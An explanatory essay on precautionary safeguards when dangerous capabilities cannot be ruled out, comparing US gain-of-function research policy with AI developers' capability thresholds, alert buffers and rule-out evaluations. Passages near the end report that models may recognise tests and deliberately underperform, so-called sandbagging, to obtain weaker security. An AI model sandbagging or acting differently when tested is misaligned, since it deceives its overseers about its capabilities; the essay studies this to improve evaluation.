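# Precautionary safeguards when a dual-use capability cannot be ruled out

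## What it means that a dangerous capability cannot be ruled out

A precautionary safeguard is a protective measure that a laboratory, company or government applies to work because nobody has shown that it is safe, even though nobody has shown that it is dangerous either. Such safeguards matter most for dual-use work, which can serve both beneficial and seriously harmful ends. Examples include research on pathogens and the development of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. In both fields, people regularly have to decide what to do before they know how dangerous the work is.

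*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal agencies from funding dangerous gain-of-function research. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. It counts as dangerous if it could do serious damage to society and is meant to produce, produces, or has a substantial risk of producing one of seven listed outcomes, such as greater transmissibility. If a federally funded virologist's experiment takes an unexpected turn and may now meet this definition, she must stop at once and report it within 24 hours, even if she hasn't established that it does.

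Eighteen days after that policy appeared, OpenAI made a similar announcement about Astra, a model it had not yet released. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Astra's early test results were strong enough that the company could not rule out a "Critical" ability to carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI tightened its security and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new controls.

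Both decisions depend on a capability threshold, a written description of an ability or an experimental outcome that calls for stronger safeguards. AI developers often arrange several thresholds on a scale. Each level, together with its safeguards, is called a capability tier. OpenAI's scale for cyber capabilities has a High tier, where the company had placed earlier models, and a Critical tier above it. Safeguards include locked laboratories, isolated computers, extra monitoring, limits on who may use a model, and halting the work.

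### Ruled out, confirmed, or neither

An assessor who measures a case against a threshold may confirm that the case crosses it, rule this out by showing with stated confidence that the case stays below it, or be unable to do either. This third result describes the assessor's evidence, so it can change even when the organism or model does not. For example, OpenAI spent 25 more days gathering evidence on Astra and then announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the Critical threshold.

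The US policy puts unresolved cases in a separate category, "potential DGOF", which covers research that could lead to one of the seven outcomes. An agency may fund this research only after an independent body has reviewed it to make sure that it is not the prohibited kind. The category needs a minimum likelihood because no biologist can rule out every strange result of every experiment. Under the policy's definition, research "has the potential" to lead to an outcome if relevant experts would expect that outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood". They need not be confident that it will happen, but an outcome they consider technically possible but highly unlikely does not count.

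Finding no evidence of danger is evidence that the danger is absent only if the assessor ran a test that would probably have caught it, a condition that is easy to overlook. An assessor who runs no tests at all can truthfully report that she found no evidence of danger.

Suppose a model fails a harmful task in all 20 attempts. A model with a true success rate of 14% would still do this about one time in twenty, so at the customary 95% confidence, the assessor has excluded only success rates above roughly 14%. For *n* independent attempts with no successes, the limit is approximately 3/*n*, so 300 straight failures would lower it to about 1%. Even a 1% success rate may be too high if an attacker can try a thousand times.

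Ruling out a dangerous capability by testing assumes that the tests resemble real use. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) points out that a general-purpose model might excel at so many tasks that testing them all is nearly impossible. Users also keep finding abilities that developers missed. Asking a language model to reason step by step turned out to improve its performance, and further training or outside tools can improve it again after release. A newer difficulty is that models increasingly distinguish tests from real deployment, so a dangerous ability may not show up in a test at all (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report*).

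Such unresolved results are not rare. Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to develop biological weapons.

### Two errors and who pays for them

An assessor who cannot rule out a dangerous capability still has to decide whether to require safeguards. She could err by imposing them on something harmless or by releasing something dangerous without them.

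If both costs were known, the choice would be simple. Let *p* be the probability that the case crosses the threshold, *S* the cost of a needless safeguard and *H* the harm from an unguarded dangerous case. Assume also that the safeguard works. Then safeguarding has the lower expected cost when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*S*, that is, when

*p* > *S* / (*S* + *H*).

If the harm would be 99 times as large as the cost of the safeguard, a probability of harm just above 1% is enough to justify the safeguard. But nobody has good values for these quantities. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) judge in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to settle such decisions by themselves.

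The two harms also fall on different people. When a safeguard turns out to be needless, the researcher loses months of work, the developer loses sales, and patients or customers lose whatever the work would have given them. Anderljung and colleagues observe that nearly all attempts to stop bad uses of AI also hinder good uses. Acting too early may also do slower harm by entrenching a measure that does not work. Bengio and colleagues include this risk in what they call the "evidence dilemma", because a policymaker who instead waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

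When an unclear case is wrongly judged safe, the harm falls mostly on people who had no part in the decision. The US policy's examples include a surge of hospital admissions that impairs the health system, and trade losses in agriculture. The researcher or company usually makes the first judgement. They bear the burden of caution immediately but would suffer only a fraction of the harm from a disaster, which gives them a reason to call an unclear case safe. The policy shifts some of the consequences back to researchers, who may lose current federal funding and up to five years of eligibility for more if they fail to recognize and report unanticipated DGOF research. For AI, Anderljung and colleagues doubted that self-regulation would be enough and suggested giving a public authority the power to penalize developers.

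How much evidence should be enough to rule out a danger therefore depends partly on values. The philosopher Daniel Steel argues in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* that the standard of proof for the safety of new technologies reflects a judgement about how bad unnecessary regulation is compared with damage to health or the environment. So two competent assessors could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether they had ruled the danger out.

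### The precautionary principle and its critics

Environmental regulators faced this problem long before AI developers did, and their best-known answer is the precautionary principle. Its most cited statement is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under this principle, where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. The principle is limited to grave threats and to measures worth their cost, and it does not specify which measure a government should take.

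Other statements go much further. The Wingspread Declaration, which a group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists issued in 1998, covers any threat of harm to health or the environment and places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein ranks these statements from weak to strong. He considers the weak versions sensible, even truisms, since people buy smoke alarms without expecting a fire. He defines the strong version as requiring regulation whenever there is a possible risk, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high.

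Sunstein objects that the strong version of the precautionary principle gives no direction at all. Regulation and its absence both create risks, so a regulator who must avoid every possible risk may not regulate, refrain from regulating, or do anything in between. He thinks the principle looks usable only because people overlook some of the risks, for instance by fearing a new loss more than they regret a benefit that never arrives. In pathogen research, for example, stopping an experiment removes the risk of a laboratory-made outbreak, but it may also delay a vaccine against a natural one. In a footnote to its policy, the US government acknowledges that some of this research will contribute to medical countermeasures and that this benefit should be weighed against the risks.

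One reply is that Sunstein has made the strong precautionary principle more extreme than its defenders intend. In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, Sachs reads it mainly as a rule that makes firms responsible for researching the risks of their products before harm occurs. It then neither demands the elimination of all risk nor ignores trade-offs. This reading suits cases where a capability cannot be ruled out, because the party who wants to proceed is often the one best placed to run the missing test. It does not settle what should happen if the test is inconclusive.

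Steel takes the objection more seriously. He rejects the common fix of setting a minimum level of evidence below which the principle does not apply, because, he argues, the contradiction returns once the evidence for the precaution's own harms reaches that level. The "non-trivial likelihood" in the US policy is a minimum of this sort, so it cannot answer Sunstein on its own. Steel relies instead on proportionality, the idea that the force of a precaution should match the plausibility and severity of the threat, which he divides into two requirements. Consistency requires that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution not also recommend against it. Efficiency requires preferring the less costly of the precautions that meet the first requirement.

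Steel illustrates this with climate change. Suppose the rule is to restrict any activity that has a scientifically plausible route to catastrophe. Unchecked warming has such a route, because many millions of people could suffer severely. A carbon tax would cost an estimated 1% to 3.5% of world output by 2050, which is a large cost but, in Steel's view, not a catastrophic one. The rule therefore recommends the tax and does not also recommend against it.

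Steel adds a requirement that decision-makers avoid rules that let uncertainty prevent action. The inequality above is such a rule if a regulator insists on a reliable estimate of *p* before acting, because she may wait a long time for one when the pathogen or model is new.

In a review of Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Manson objects that the book never makes clear what a catastrophe is, or how to compare a catastrophe for health with one for the economy. He also suspects that the same possible harm is counted twice if scientists lean towards caution when they judge the evidence and regulators then apply a cautious rule to the scientists' report.

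Both objections apply to dual-use work, though not equally to every safeguard. A few weeks' pause on one experiment easily passes the consistency test, because it is hard to describe a plausible way for the pause to cause a disaster. A permanent ban on a whole line of vaccine research might fail the test, and its supporters would have to answer Manson's question about comparing catastrophes. Sunstein's objection seems much stronger against sweeping and permanent precautions than against limited ones. Under the weak version, he suggests matching the response to the evidence: more research when the evidence is weak, public disclosure when it is somewhat stronger, and regulatory controls when it is stronger still.

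### Fixing the response in advance

Any application of the precautionary principle has to specify a harm, a standard of evidence and a precaution. An if-then commitment specifies all three before the evidence arrives, by stating which safeguard will follow if a model or an experiment reaches a given threshold. OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets out its thresholds, in December 2023, more than two and a half years before its announcement about Astra.

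One reason to decide early is that once a model is finished and a launch date is near, a company has a strong incentive to find the evidence unconvincing. Koessler and colleagues similarly argue that setting limits on acceptable risk in advance may prevent motivated reasoning and ensure that companies act on their results. They still prefer capability thresholds as the routine trigger for safeguards, because it is easier to evaluate what a model can do than to estimate the chance of a disaster.

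Early commitments may lock in the wrong safeguards, because nobody has yet seen the capability they are meant to address. Most such commitments in AI are also voluntary, so the company that made one can usually change it.

The rule "if the model crosses the threshold, then apply the safeguard" also does not cover the case where an assessor cannot tell whether the model has crossed it. Unless the rule includes a clause for doubt, an inconclusive test has the same practical effect as a clean one. The US policy covers doubt with the words "may meet", and OpenAI in effect did the same when it treated "cannot rule out" as grounds for stricter controls.

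### Where pathogens and AI models differ

Under the US policy, researchers must compare their plans with the definitions before they apply for federal money, so a pathogen experiment can be stopped before anyone makes a risky modification. Reviewers at that stage have nothing to test and must predict the outcome from what experts know about similar work, because running the experiment could create the organism they are worried about.

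An assessor can usually test a finished AI model, or an early version of it, thousands of times with different tools and instructions before any customer uses it. But by then the developer already holds the model's weights, the files of numbers that training produces and that a computer needs to run the model. Anderljung and colleagues stress that thieves can take these files before release. After Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model in early 2023, users posted them on several websites within a week. Running a trained model also costs far less than training one, so far more people could misuse a stolen model than could have built it. This is why OpenAI's first measures for Astra included stronger protection of the weights and isolated test environments, well before customer access became a question.

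Pathogen research also produces methods and results that people can copy, and the US policy's listed safeguards include cybersecurity and advance notice to journals. The fields overlap when researchers use computers to design biological agents. The policy does not prohibit purely computational design unless it involves a foreign institution or person that the government classes as a concern, but a plan to make the designed agent in a laboratory falls under the same rules as any other experiment.

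## Defining the threshold that has to be ruled out

A capability threshold specifies an outcome that assessors fear, such as a virus that spreads more easily or a model that helps a novice make a weapon, and how likely that outcome must be before safeguards apply. The required likelihood largely determines how often assessors cannot rule a case out.

300 straight failures exclude only success rates above about 1%. That is enough to clear a model if the threshold is a success rate of 20% or 1%, but a threshold of 0.1% would require almost 3,000 straight failures. If the threshold sets no minimum success rate, no number of failures can rule out the capability.

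Reviewers of pathogen research have to estimate the chance without such tests. Policies express the required likelihood in phrases such as "reasonably anticipated" or "substantial risk", so two reviewers may agree that the chance is 5% and still disagree about whether 5% is a "substantial risk".

### "Reasonably anticipated"

The feared outcomes in biology have changed little in over twenty years. *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, a 2004 US National Research Council report usually called the Fink Report, recommended expert review of seven kinds of "experiments of concern": those that would make a vaccine ineffective, give a pathogen resistance to useful drugs, make a microbe more virulent, make it more transmissible, change which species it infects, help it escape detection, or enable someone to turn it into a weapon.

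*Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) traces the government's 2012 policy on dual use research of concern (DURC) to that report. The policy defined DURC as life sciences research that "can be reasonably anticipated" to yield knowledge or products that someone could directly misapply to cause serious and widespread harm. Formal oversight covered only experiments that involved at least one of 15 listed agents and toxins and that aimed to produce one of seven effects or could be reasonably anticipated to do so.

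The policy did not explain how likely an effect had to be before a scientist should reasonably anticipate it. In 2023, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, criticized the same gap in a 2017 framework for research that might create or use enhanced pandemic pathogens. It found that the health department had given funding agencies no standard for interpreting "reasonably anticipated". Two officials could therefore follow the rules and reach opposite decisions on the same proposal.

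A new policy in 2024 partly answered the question. Its Category 1 covered DURC, with a much longer list of agents than before, and its Category 2 covered work expected to create or use a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential. It defined "reasonably anticipated" as having a non-trivial likelihood, which excludes highly unlikely outcomes. The 2026 policy repeated this test almost word for word. The definition set a minimum likelihood for reviewers but did not quantify it, so "non-trivial" could mean 5% to one virologist and 0.5% to another who was thinking about a pandemic. President Trump withdrew the 2024 policy in May 2025, the month it was due to take effect.

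### The wording of July 2026

The July 2026 policy on dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research replaced the 2024 policy. The new policy's list of outcomes closely follows the 2012 list, but its entry on disrupting immunity omits the 2012 exemption for work with a clinical or agricultural justification.

Under the US government's definition, research is DGOF if it "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" a listed outcome. Research therefore qualifies if the researcher aims for such an outcome, however small the chance of success, or if it produces one, even unintentionally. Other research qualifies only if the risk is substantial. Potential DGOF is research that "could potentially result" in one of the same outcomes.

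Both definitions also require that the research could have "significant negative societal consequences", meaning substantial damage to an area such as public health, agriculture, the economy or national security. The damage may come from an information hazard, which is knowledge that helps someone cause harm. An experiment could therefore qualify because of what its publication would reveal, even if nothing could escape from the laboratory.

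DGOF and potential DGOF involve the same outcomes and consequences, so when a researcher neither aims at a listed outcome nor produces one, they differ only in likelihood. Yet the policy does not define "substantial risk" or "could potentially result". It does define "has the potential" as a non-trivial likelihood, but that phrase is not in the definition of DGOF or potential DGOF and appears mainly in the duties of researchers and institutions. For example, a university must set up a review committee if it supports federally funded research that "has the potential for DGOF".

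The non-trivial minimum is most sensibly read as applying to potential DGOF as well, because otherwise reviewers would have to examine every experiment with a conceivable route to a listed outcome. But a cautious university lawyer could argue that the drafters would have used the same phrase in both places if they had wanted a single standard.

The rule for stopping work already under way is broader still. Researchers should halt a project that has not been independently reviewed if it "has the potential to meet the definition of potential DGOF research". This wording combines two likelihoods. If "non-trivial" meant 5% for both, the rule would cover a project with a 5% chance of becoming work that itself had a 5% chance of a listed outcome. The combined chance is 0.25%, which many experts would call highly unlikely.

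"Substantial risk" is ambiguous in a different way. In everyday speech, it means a fairly high probability of harm. In risk analysis, risk usually combines probability with severity, so a 1% chance of a pandemic could be substantial even if a 30% chance of a mild crop disease was not. Most borderline projects would be eligible for review under the everyday meaning, but the technical meaning would prohibit those with the worst possible outcomes. The policy gives funding agencies 120 days to issue guidance that includes review standards, which could settle which meaning applies.

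### Lists of agents and descriptions of risk

The US government calls its new definitions a shift from a "list-based" to a "risk-based" approach. They drop the list of agents but keep the list of outcomes. The policy now covers any microorganism, infectious material or biologically derived toxin that can cause disease or other harm in a living thing, or that can spoil food, water or equipment.

This definition is extremely broad. A mould that rots stored grain qualifies as a biological agent, and making it hardier would increase its "stability", which is a listed outcome. Only the requirement of significant societal consequences then keeps ordinary research on the mould out of the policy, and that requirement also depends on judgement.

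A list of agents is much easier to apply. A researcher can check it in a minute, and two universities will get the same answer. But a dangerous project may involve an unlisted agent. The 15 agents listed in 2012 included no coronavirus, and a list cannot include an organism that someone designs on a computer next year. The 2026 policy covers plans to make such an organism in the laboratory, even if it isn't listed.

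The best evidence on how broad definitions work in practice comes from a two-day workshop that Gillum and colleagues held in October 2024 with 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and scientists. Participants supported the aims of the 2024 policy but found its key terms undefined or inconsistent. One said the people responsible for carrying it out "literally don't know how to apply this". Another worried that two institutions would apply the same rules differently.

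The organizers invited the participants through professional networks, and the policy had not yet taken effect, so the workshop recorded expected difficulties and did not measure how often institutions would have disagreed. It also took place almost two years before the 2026 definitions. Still, the complaints probably apply more strongly to those definitions, because the 2024 policy kept a list of agents for most of its scope. The possible loss of funding for failing to report DGOF research gives scientists another reason to report doubtful cases or avoid them.

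There is a good argument for a broad definition. When a policy relies on a list, a dangerous project that falls outside it goes unreviewed and unnoticed, whereas a vague definition at least prompts discussion. The workshop's participants wanted more precise definitions and practical examples, but did not ask for a return to a short list. Such definitions and examples would allow a policy to stay broad while showing reviewers how to treat common cases.

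### One project under three policies

In a hypothetical project, a federally funded laboratory wants to alter the virus that caused the 2003 SARS outbreak so that it grows better in culture, which would make vaccine research cheaper. The scientists do not want a more transmissible virus. Experts put the chance of creating one by accident at about 5% and agree that its escape could be disastrous.

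Under the 2012 policy, the reviewers would stop at the first step, because the SARS virus is not among the 15 agents. The project would need no DURC safeguards and would only have to follow the ordinary rules for handling the virus, although after 2017 the separate framework for pandemic pathogens might have applied. If the project had used a listed virus, the need for a risk mitigation plan would have depended on whether the university considered a 5% chance "reasonably anticipated". If it did, it would have had to agree on the plan with the funding agency.

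The 2024 wording clearly covers the project. Few experts would call a 5% chance of a more transmissible SARS virus "highly unlikely", so the outcome counts as reasonably anticipated. Because the result could be a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential, the project would probably fall into Category 2, and the funding agency would have to send it for department-level review before funding it.

Under the 2026 policy, the project is at least potential DGOF research, so it needs a favourable recommendation from an independent review body. But a reviewer who thinks that "substantial risk" includes severity could classify it as DGOF, in which case no federal agency may fund it. The safeguard therefore ranges from none to a complete ban on federal funding, even though the experiment, the evidence and the 5% estimate stay the same.

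In the same example, the effect of a small reduction in risk depends on the year. Suppose the scientists redesign the project and the experts lower their estimate to 0.5%. In 2012 this would have made no difference, because the virus was not on the list. In 2024 it might have exempted the project from special review. In 2026 it could move the project from prohibited to reviewable, or from reviewable to unrestricted, depending on how the reviewers interpret the undefined phrases.

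### How AI developers describe dangerous capabilities

AI developers define their thresholds by what a model can do or help someone do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A High capability significantly increases the risk from an existing route to such harm, while a Critical capability creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent.

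| Tier | What the model can do | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| High, biological and chemical | Give a novice meaningful help that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat | Strong security controls, and strong protection against misuse before release |
| Critical, biological and chemical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard |
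| High, cyber | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful security flaws | As for High in biology, plus protection against a misaligned model (one that acts against its developer's intentions) before large-scale internal use |
| Critical, cyber | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal alone | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard |

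The word "meaningful" in the High biology tier refers to uplift, which is how much a tool raises a person's success at a harmful task over what they could do without it. OpenAI measures uplift against a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021. If assessors instead compared each model with its predecessor, a series of small improvements could add up to a dangerous capability without any one model crossing the threshold.

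Other words remain open to interpretation, including "reasonably" well-defended targets and "many" critical systems. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the High cyber threshold as vague and the Critical one as extremely high. It also objects to the emphasis on automation, since a model could make human attackers far more effective before it automated their work. This objection is a good one, because a team that completed a month's work in a day could do enormous damage even if its members still approved every step.

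OpenAI published the wording of its Critical threshold in April 2025 and judged in September 2026 that Astra met it. When it announced this, OpenAI described the threshold as finding and exploiting unknown flaws across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". Read literally, this is easier to satisfy than the published phrase "without human intervention", because it allows a person to step in occasionally. OpenAI may only have wanted a plainer sentence, but an assessor with a borderline model would have to choose between the two wordings.

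OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would develop the framework further. It was still using the two tiers in November, when it rated its GPT-6 Cyber model Critical, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has changed its thresholds more. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had two thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model reached CBRN-3 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use such weapons. It reached CBRN-4 if it could substantially improve a moderately resourced state's weapons development.

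Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026. The July 2026 version limits both thresholds to chemical and biological weapons. The threshold for known weapons, called CB-1, still concerns people with a basic technical background, but the weapons must now have "serious potential for catastrophic damages". An assessor could therefore rule out CB-1 for a model that helps only with small-scale poisonings, which the older wording did not clearly allow.

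The threshold for novel weapons, CB-2, now concerns a well-resourced team and no longer refers to states. Such a team might, for example, have millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading programs. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace one of the perhaps few hundred world-leading specialists whom the team would otherwise need to design and deploy a weapon. The harm must be at least comparable to that of COVID-19. For this threshold, the baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

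CB-2 is more specific than CBRN-4 about who might use the model and what they would lack without it, but it may be no easier to test. Ideally, an evaluator would compare a team using the model with a team that had recruited a top specialist, but there are very few such specialists to take part.

Neither version of Anthropic's policy contains a firm threshold for cyberattacks. In 2025, Anthropic listed cyber operations as a capability needing continued assessment, because the right threshold and safeguards were unclear. The four thresholds in the July 2026 policy concern misaligned AI systems, the automation of research, and the two kinds of weapons. A model could therefore fall into a named cyber tier at OpenAI, while Anthropic has no equivalent tier.

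Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". Under the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, a model reaches the level for CBRN weapons if it gives actors with low to medium resources enough uplift to add expected harm on a severe scale. Expected harm is probability multiplied by size, so a small increase in the chance of a huge disaster could count. This makes the threshold harder to assess, because an assessor must estimate how many people would try to misuse the model and how often they would succeed, as well as what the model can do.

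### How sure the developer has to be

A threshold includes both a description of a dangerous ability and a standard for how certain an assessor must be that a model has it. Developers set that standard in their procedures, and it can change from one step to the next.

OpenAI's framework applies to any new deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards do not address. OpenAI begins work on new safeguards when a model "appears likely" to cross such a threshold, even before a formal decision. A 20% chance that a model has crossed the threshold would presumably be plausible but not likely, so OpenAI would have to test the model but would not yet have to prepare safeguards.

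In practice, OpenAI has been more cautious than that. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, records that the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had crossed it, even without direct evidence. It applied this standard to Astra in August 2026. The standard matters greatly for the 20% model, because a one-in-five chance is well short of likely but still far too high to count as ruled out.

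The *Frontier Governance Framework* has upper tiers for biology and cyber that closely match High and Critical in the *Preparedness Framework*, but it defines harm very differently. The risks it covers include a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, far below the latter's thousands of deaths. If assessors interpret "meaningful" help in light of the harm they are trying to prevent, the same words could lead them to different answers.

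### Alert thresholds and buffers

A developer that waits for a model to reach a capability threshold may act too late. The model can improve between tests, and a test may understate what a skilled user could get out of the model. Developers therefore set an alert threshold, a lower test score that triggers action early. The gap between the two thresholds is called the buffer.

The size of the buffer should depend on how fast models improve, how often the developer tests them and how far the test might be wrong. Let *T* be the score that corresponds to the capability threshold, *g* the fastest plausible gain per month, *m* the number of months between tests and *e* the largest likely underestimate. A simple alert threshold is then

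*A* = *T* − *gm* − *e*.

Suppose the capability threshold corresponds to a score of 80, models gain up to 5 points a month, tests take place every three months, and a test may understate ability by 10 points. The alert threshold should then be 80 − 15 − 10 = 55. If it were set at 70, a model that scored 69 would not trigger the alert, although its true level might be 79 and it could cross the capability threshold within weeks. With the lower alert threshold, some models will trigger safeguards when they are still 20 points short of the capability threshold. More frequent testing reduces this problem because it allows a smaller buffer without adding risk.

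This calculation requires knowing which score corresponds to the capability threshold, and usually nobody does. A test of laboratory knowledge, for example, measures only part of what a novice would need to make a weapon. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" on its automated tests, which are scores that suggest a model may have reached a capability threshold. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that some tests can help rule out a capability, but that passing them does not prove the model has it. A poor result on a necessary step is evidence against the capability because the whole task requires that step, but a good result does not show that the other steps can be completed.

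Google DeepMind's early-warning tests use an "alert threshold" meant to flag a model that may reach a critical capability level before the next round of testing. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, but the company judged that it had not reached the critical level.

Anthropic's 2025 policy used a wider buffer and put the burden of proof on the company, which had to show that a model was "sufficiently far below" the relevant thresholds to keep it under basic safeguards. Anthropic required a full assessment when training a model involved a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms, or after six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and other techniques. The assessment had to conclude that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold unless widely available techniques made a surprising advance.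 This margin allowed for the possibility that someone would steal the model and improve it in the months after the test.

If Anthropic could not show this, it would act as though the model had crossed the threshold. It would apply AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of stronger protections against misuse and theft, and then check whether the model also needed the next level up. In a footnote, Anthropic anticipated a long period in which it could neither show that models were close to a threshold nor rule out the risk.

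The lower of Anthropic's two thresholds for research automation was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. As an alert, Anthropic used a lesser ability rather than a score. It considered a model safely below the threshold if the model could not yet complete a wide range of software tasks lasting two to eight hours. Such a milestone is easier to test than the full threshold and gives the company time to prepare, but it works only if no model can reach the dangerous ability without passing the milestone first.

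Anthropic's 2026 rewrite moved away from fixed levels. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will determine whether a model has passed a threshold, so it recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their models will not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. The burden of proof is still on the developer, but this is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow it alone. A strong argument is also harder to define in advance than a score, and Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment.

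For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. A developer that always keeps such protections in place has less need to determine whether each new model crosses CB-1. CB-2 is harder to handle this way because Anthropic recommends a standard of protection against well-resourced attackers, but itself promises only safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 across a wider range of uses. Wrongly concluding that a model is below CB-2 would therefore matter more.

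## Testing whether the capability can be ruled out

Evaluators can't ask a novice to build a biological weapon to find out whether an AI model would help, so they test the model on an easier task that anyone building the weapon would also have to complete. If the model fails this task even with good tools and expert prompting, they conclude that it would fail the harder one too. Anthropic calls this a rule-out evaluation in its system card for Claude Opus 4, the report on tests and safeguards that it published with the model in May 2025. In a rule-in evaluation, good performance on a demanding task shows that the model has crossed the threshold. Rule-in evaluations are much harder to run and usually require trials with human participants. Most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out evaluations.

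The inference can go wrong if the feared act does not require the easier task, if the evaluators get less out of the model than an attacker would, or if they try too few times. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) places this reasoning inside a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. An "inability argument" is the claim that a system could not cause serious harm even if it tried. Reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise, so an ambiguous test does not help the developer. The paper's sketched example also includes a margin for a year of better prompting and tools, after which the developer would have to argue the case again.

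Many tests have a range of inconclusive scores. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic treated scores below 50% as ruling out the need for ASL-3 safeguards, scores above 80% as evidence of the need, and scores in between as a reason for more testing. Claude Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model in the same system card, scored 55% and 63.5%, so the tasks did not rule out the need for ASL-3 safeguards for either model. Anthropic still concluded that Sonnet 4 was below the threshold, because experts who tried to misuse it found it clearly weaker than Opus 4, and novices gained less from it in a trial. That conclusion may well be right, but it rests on this other evidence and not on the virology scores.

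### Getting the model to do its best

A test measures a model together with the prompts and tools that the evaluators gave it. Elicitation means choosing these prompts and tools, and sometimes training the model further, to bring out the most it can do.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example of weak elicitation. In one cybersecurity test, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the test's examples of a common software flaw. Another team gave the same model better scaffolding, which is software that supplies tools and organizes the model's work, and it exploited 71% of them on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. More attempts with the original setup would have made the 5% estimate more precise, but would not have shown what the model could do with better scaffolding.

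Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can establish a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound. A success proves that the model has the capability, but a failure may only mean that nobody has found the right method yet. Developers can therefore confirm a capability, as OpenAI eventually did with Astra, more easily than they can rule it out.

This is too pessimistic as a general verdict on misuse, and Barnett and Thiergart themselves allow an exception. To rule out misuse, an evaluator only needs to be better at finding dangerous uses than the people who might attack; she doesn't need to find everything the model could do. Evaluators can have advantages, such as a version of the model without safety training, or permission to train it for the dangerous task. They can probably outperform an amateur, but perhaps not a state. Anyone who stole the model's weights would have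 the same advantages, so a claim to have ruled out misuse depends partly on how well the developer protects the weights.

Anthropic tries to gain this advantage by testing a "helpful-only" model, a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Even this can understate what the model can do. On one of the virology tasks, the final versions of the Claude 4 models scored higher than the helpful-only versions. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that the helpful-only version of Claude Mythos 5.1 still occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of biology tasks. The company believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions. That is plausible if the fraction is really small, but an evaluator should treat a refusal as a missing result, because someone who got past the refusal might have received a correct answer.

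A model might also fail on purpose. Barnett and Thiergart argue, but do not test, that a model could recognize a test for hacking ability and do badly so that its developer applies weaker security. One proposed remedy is to train the model on correct answers until it shows what it can do. This may work for known security flaws, where people can supply the answers, but nobody can write training examples of an attack that no human has discovered. An evaluator could also check whether a model does worse on dangerous questions than on harmless ones of similar difficulty, but leftover refusals like those of Mythos 5.1 would produce the same pattern without deception.

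### Tests that stop being informative

A test can help rule out a capability only while models still fail it. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that models rapidly approached perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests of biological risk, which evaluators call saturation. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about laboratory problems, Anthropic's alert threshold was the average expert score of 22.1%. Opus 4 exceeded it, as did Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older model that Anthropic had released under its basic safeguards, so the test could no longer help rule out the capability in either model.

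Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) observes that determining a model's status takes longer as the model approaches a threshold. One reason is that once models saturate the easy tests, the remaining ones are slower, more expensive and harder to interpret. Anthropic had no clear pass mark for a set of questions on creative biology, so it looked for large jumps between models. Because small improvements can add up, it did not treat the absence of a jump as strong evidence that a model was below the threshold.

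If test questions leak onto the internet and their answers end up in a model's training data, the model's score will be too high, and the likely mistake is a false alarm. In a trial that compares people with and without a model, however, a leak can hide a danger. People in the internet-only group may find the answers with a search engine, which raises their scores and makes the model look less useful than it is.

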